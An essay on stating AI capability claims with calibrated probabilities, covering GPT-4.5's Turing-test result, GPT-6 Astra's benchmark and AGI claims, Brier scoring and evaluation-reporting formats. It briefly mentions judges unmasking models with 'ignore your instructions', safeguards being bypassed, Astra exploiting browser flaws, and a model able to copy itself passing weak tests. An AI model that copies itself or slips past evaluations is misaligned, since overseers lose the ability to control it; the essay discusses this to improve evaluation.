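> An IBM computer has translated about sixty short Russian sentences, mostly about chemistry. Its makers chose the sentences and spent months preparing its six rules and 250 dictionary entries to suit them. IBM reported no wrong translations, but random errors stopped the machine twice. Nobody has tried it on other sentences or compared it with a human translator, so its success rate on ordinary Russian is unknown. It cannot handle negatives, questions or sentences with two clauses. With more nouns in its dictionary, it could probably translate other chemistry sentences of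 the same pattern (90%). Useful translation of whole articles within five years is unlikely (15%). A correct translation of a page chosen by an outsider, with no new rules, would greatly raise the 15% estimate.

The 15% figure reflects hindsight. A reporter who trusted the project's leaders might have written 60%, and readers could have held the newspaper to that figure in 1959. A reporter could have written the rest of the statement by asking questions on the day.

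*Before:* "AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans" (UC San Diego's headline about the Turing test won by GPT-4.5).

*After:* "Told to play a shy young person, GPT-4.5 passed for human in 73% of short chats"

Judges held five-minute typed conversations with a person and an AI system, knowing that one was a machine. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, give or take about 7 points, when the researchers had given it a character to play, and in 36% when they hadn't. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23%. The comparison with the human players was uneven because they had no character to play. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore its instructions. A similar model could very probably (90%) fool most people who had no warning in a short text chat, but the games are weak evidence about voice calls or deceptions that last for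 weeks. The claim would need revising if practised judges, or judges facing human players with the same character, picked the model in well under half of its games.

The rewritten version leaves out the words "Turing test", which many readers take to mean a test of thinking. It also gives a bank or an election authority more reason to worry than the original.

The statement "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and its predecessor scored 7.8%" needs revising because it omits that the two test setups differed. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same omission.

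*After:* "GPT-6 Astra learns new puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical player"

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model on puzzle games that come without instructions. With software that keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, depending on the reasoning setting. With plain software, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for the previous model. Each figure comes from a single run. With the first kind of software, the model needed fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels. It would very probably do about as well on new games of this kind (95%), though a large drop on a fresh set would undermine that claim. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they are a much weaker guide to open-ended work.

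OpenAI says in its launch post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any reasoning setting. That choice matters a great deal with the plain kind of software but hardly at all with the first kind.

A fair comparison would also give rival models equally good software. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with software built by Nvidia. Clearing a level is easier than clearing it in few moves, but the result suggests that better software accounts for a good part of the progress on these games in 2026.

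### Did GPT-6 Astra open an "AGI era"?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

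Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, usefully distinguishes two claims. One is that somebody has measured AGI and Astra passed. The other is a historical claim that people will look back on this period as the beginning of something, as they do with the first smartphones. Brockman made the second claim when he said that if people ask in a couple of years when AGI was created, "it might be about this model".

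#### The evidence offered

Brockman relied most on computer use. Fortune (2026) reports his view that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, not in one big moment, and that a model able to operate a computer could mark the start of the AGI era. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests such work, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

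These are real advances, but the standard in OpenAI's charter is different. A system must outperform people at most economically valuable work. The blog Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's launch results left out GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI did include other tests of professional work, and the results were mixed. On AutomationBench, Astra scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1% but far from mastery.

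The ranking company Artificial Analysis also ran its own tests. According to TNW, Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than its predecessor, Sol, on long knowledge-work tasks and about 80 lower on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance. By Elo's formula, Astra would win about 61% of comparisons with Sol on the first set and 39% on the second.

#### The critics

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but he was judging Astra against all human cognitive abilities. A system could fail at some tasks a child can do and still outperform people at most paid work, so Walsh could be right even if Astra met the standard in OpenAI's charter.

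Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the charter's standard itself because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and leaves out much of care and ethical judgement. Her objection is a good reason not to equate the standard with general intelligence, but researchers could still test the standard by publishing a list of weighted jobs and measuring performance on them.

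Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers have also criticized Astra's records for depending on heavy prompt optimization. But Astra still achieved eight times Sol's score on ARC Prize's own plain software, so prompt optimization can't explain the whole advance.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made the strongest version of the claim when he posted that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus replied that Huang offered no evidence and no definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang never defined the term, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write one definition of AGI and then argued from a longer list of requirements in a bet. Settling the definition before the test would address both problems.

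#### A version both sides could accept

> GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at learning unfamiliar games and somewhat better at operating ordinary software, and it has contributed to new mathematics. Its results on tests of professional work are mixed, and no published test shows that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. People may later date the beginning of AGI to about this time, depending on what later systems can do.

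Huang could not accept this statement, but Brockman could because it leaves his historical claim open, and Walsh and Johnson could because it is limited to what testers observed Astra do.

The last sentence is still too vague to check. A testable replacement would be: "By September 2029, a panel named in advance will find that AI systems outperform experienced workers on more than half of a published sample of paid tasks, weighted by wages." Brockman might give that a 90% chance and Walsh 30%, and anyone could score their forecasts in 2029.

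### Scoring confidence afterwards

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a suitable score in 1950. For N claims that turn out either true or false,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a reporter makes five claims about a new model:

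| Claim | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tester with the same setup gets within 3 points of the company's score | 0.9 | true | 0.01 |
| The model scores at least half as well on items written after its training | 0.8 | true | 0.04 |
| It still holds the record in three months | 0.7 | false | 0.49 |
| It speeds up experienced programmers in a randomized trial | 0.6 | true | 0.16 |
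| Someone gets past its safeguards within a week | 0.3 | false | 0.09 |

The squared errors add up to 0.79, so the Brier score is 0.79/5, or about 0.16. A reporter who gave the same five answers with complete certainty would also have been right four times out of five, but would have scored 0.20 because of the one mistake.

The score rewards honesty. If a claim's true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected squared error is

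q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. When the true chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected error of 0.21. Stating either 100% or 40% gives 0.30, so excessive caution adds as much error as exaggeration of the same size.

A laboratory could improve its average score by adding claims that are almost certain to be true. Readers should therefore compare forecasters on the same claims, and someone outside the laboratory should record the claims and name a judge in advance. The record also has to be long, because readers can't tell a good forecaster from a lucky one by a handful of results. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes twenty claims at 80% confidence will usually get between 13 and 19 right.

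Some forecasters already publish claims in this form. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the longest METR time horizon would exceed 40 hours by the end of 2026. That forecast will have a squared error of 0.64 if it does and 0.04 if it doesn't.

### Formats for reporting capability

The most common format is the system card, a document in which a company describes a new model's tests and safeguards. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found that Astra's card omitted even the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2%. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points with 100 items and about 0.6 with 5,000.

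That number would have helped readers on launch day. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the 4.2% had changed to 2% within hours and later back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some other changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points with the version of the model, the software and the run, and that it had corrected scores to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considered late changes normal, but wanted companies to report what had changed in the test whenever they revised a score.

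A capability profile gives several scores instead of one. In June 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published trial indicators that rate AI on nine scales, including language, creativity and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. The OECD's experts placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on each scale. A minister can grasp such a profile quickly, but the levels are broad and the ratings soon go out of date.

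ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, produces a finer profile by rating the questions as well as the models. A language model rates how much each question demands on 18 scales, such as reasoning, specialist knowledge and how unusual the question is. A model's level on a scale is the demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Testers can expect a model at level 3 for reasoning and 4 for knowledge to struggle with a question that demands 5 for reasoning and 1 for knowledge, even if the model has never seen a similar question. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed. Models' abilities tend to rise together, so the 18 scales may add little to a ranking and are mainly useful for describing what a task requires.

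The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts backed by over 30 countries and international organizations, expresses confidence in words. It warns that it is difficult to prove "with high-confidence" that a system cannot do certain dangerous tasks, because performance depends on the test examples and the prompt. Such wording is easy to read but hard to score unless the writer attaches a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for some terms, defining "likely" as a chance of at least 66%.

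Official guidance on reporting evaluations is new. In January 2026 NIST published a draft on automated benchmark tests, which advises testers to quantify uncertainty, share details of the test and claim only what the test supports. The industry consortium MLCommons had already taken a similar approach to its own safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (2025) identifies scores reported without their uncertainty as a risk to readers, and its remedy is to display the uncertainty prominently beside the result.

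Under the newest arrangement, outside assessors work inside the laboratories. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

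| Format | What it describes | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| System card | one company's model | the company |
| OECD indicators | AI in general | the OECD |
| ADeLe profile | one model and the tasks it attempts | whoever runs the test |
| International AI Safety Report | research on AI as a whole | its independent writers |
| NIST's draft guidance | how to test and report | the tester, because the guidance is voluntary |
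| METR staff at Anthropic | evidence inside the company | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | evidence within an agreed scope | the assessors, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. METR could at least tell readers that the evidence was missing, whereas readers of a system card get no such notice.

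### How readers interpret capability claims

Few studies have tested how the public interprets reports of AI capability, and there is even less evidence about policymakers. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that policymakers lean on benchmarks because the scores are quantitative and easy to collect, and then have to reinterpret them for their own settings. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had also become a routine part of how businesses choose a model. Neither source measured what readers believed after seeing a score.

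The closest experiment on wording, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), compared Americans' opinions before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Some participants read that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Across 815 usable responses, the human-like wording made no substantial difference to opinions about matters such as losing control of AI or replacing doctors. A separate set of articles about catastrophic risks did change opinions. The experiment lasted one session and did not ask what current systems can do, but it suggests that a writer with limited time should worry more about leaving out a test condition than about using the verb "think".

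Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge AI by what is hard for humans, so they treat a success on a task they find difficult, or a failure on one they find easy, as strong evidence about the system's overall performance. A reader who learns that a model has solved a famous mathematics problem may therefore assume it can also read a bus timetable correctly.

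A later experiment complicates this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people used an AI system that drew diagrams with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. More errors made people use it less, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. People may react differently to errors when using a tool than when forming an opinion of it.

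*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of such expectations across 79 tasks. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them on questions they got wrong. A statement of capability should therefore name an easy task that the system fails, if there is one, since readers are unlikely to guess it.

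Shorter formats seem to help. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public compared a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report. The card did better on every measure in all three groups, although some participants found it too simple for complex decisions. By contrast, the ten users who assessed *BenchmarkCards* (2024), a standard format for documenting benchmarks, all had experience of testing models, so their approval is little evidence of how lay readers would respond.

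None of these studies tested whether a fuller statement leaves readers with more accurate beliefs. Researchers could test this by showing one group the 99.9% headline and another the rewritten version, then asking both groups how likely Astra is to succeed at each of twenty other tasks. They could then run the tasks and compare the groups' Brier scores, with the lower score indicating the better statement.

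### Three objections

A single general-purpose score can hide what a buyer needs to know when choosing a model. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and Sol scored 60.9. A reader who saw only those scores would have missed a doubling on AutomationBench. It's better to give people who want one number a figure that fits their decision, with its main condition attached, such as "174 of 200 letters on a heart ward".

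Plain counts also let non-specialists join the discussion. Branford and Kraft argue that headline scores exclude users, journalists and policymakers by making AI seem beyond their understanding. A nurse may have no opinion about an index of 61.2 but can argue about whether those 174 letters were really fit to send.

Another objection is that people don't read caveats. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) cites estimates that people never clicked on 59% of the links shared on Twitter, and that about 75% of news links forwarded on Facebook came from people who had not opened them. This is a good argument for putting the most important condition in the headline, as in "sixty prepared sentences", and for not leaving the others until the last paragraph.

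Caveats can also disappear in retelling. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) examined texts about artificial sweeteners that AI systems had retold about a hundred times in a chain. Cautious language became more assertive, and readers rated the final versions as more credible. A number or a concrete noun may survive retelling better than "may" or "possibly", though the experiment did not test that.

The most serious objection is that careful wording can hide real danger when a writer treats caution about a claim as a reason to play down the risk. But a statement can include its conditions and still be alarming. For example, OpenAI reported that, without its safeguards, Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-protected web browsers.

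The danger is greater when a test finds nothing. "We found no evidence that the model can copy itself" sounds reassuring even if the test was poor. A calibrated version would be: "The model failed our test, but a model that can copy itself would fail it about half the time. We think there is a 15% chance that this model can." Most people would not board an aircraft with a 15% chance of a serious fault, and a regulator given this estimate can ask for a better test before the company releases the model.
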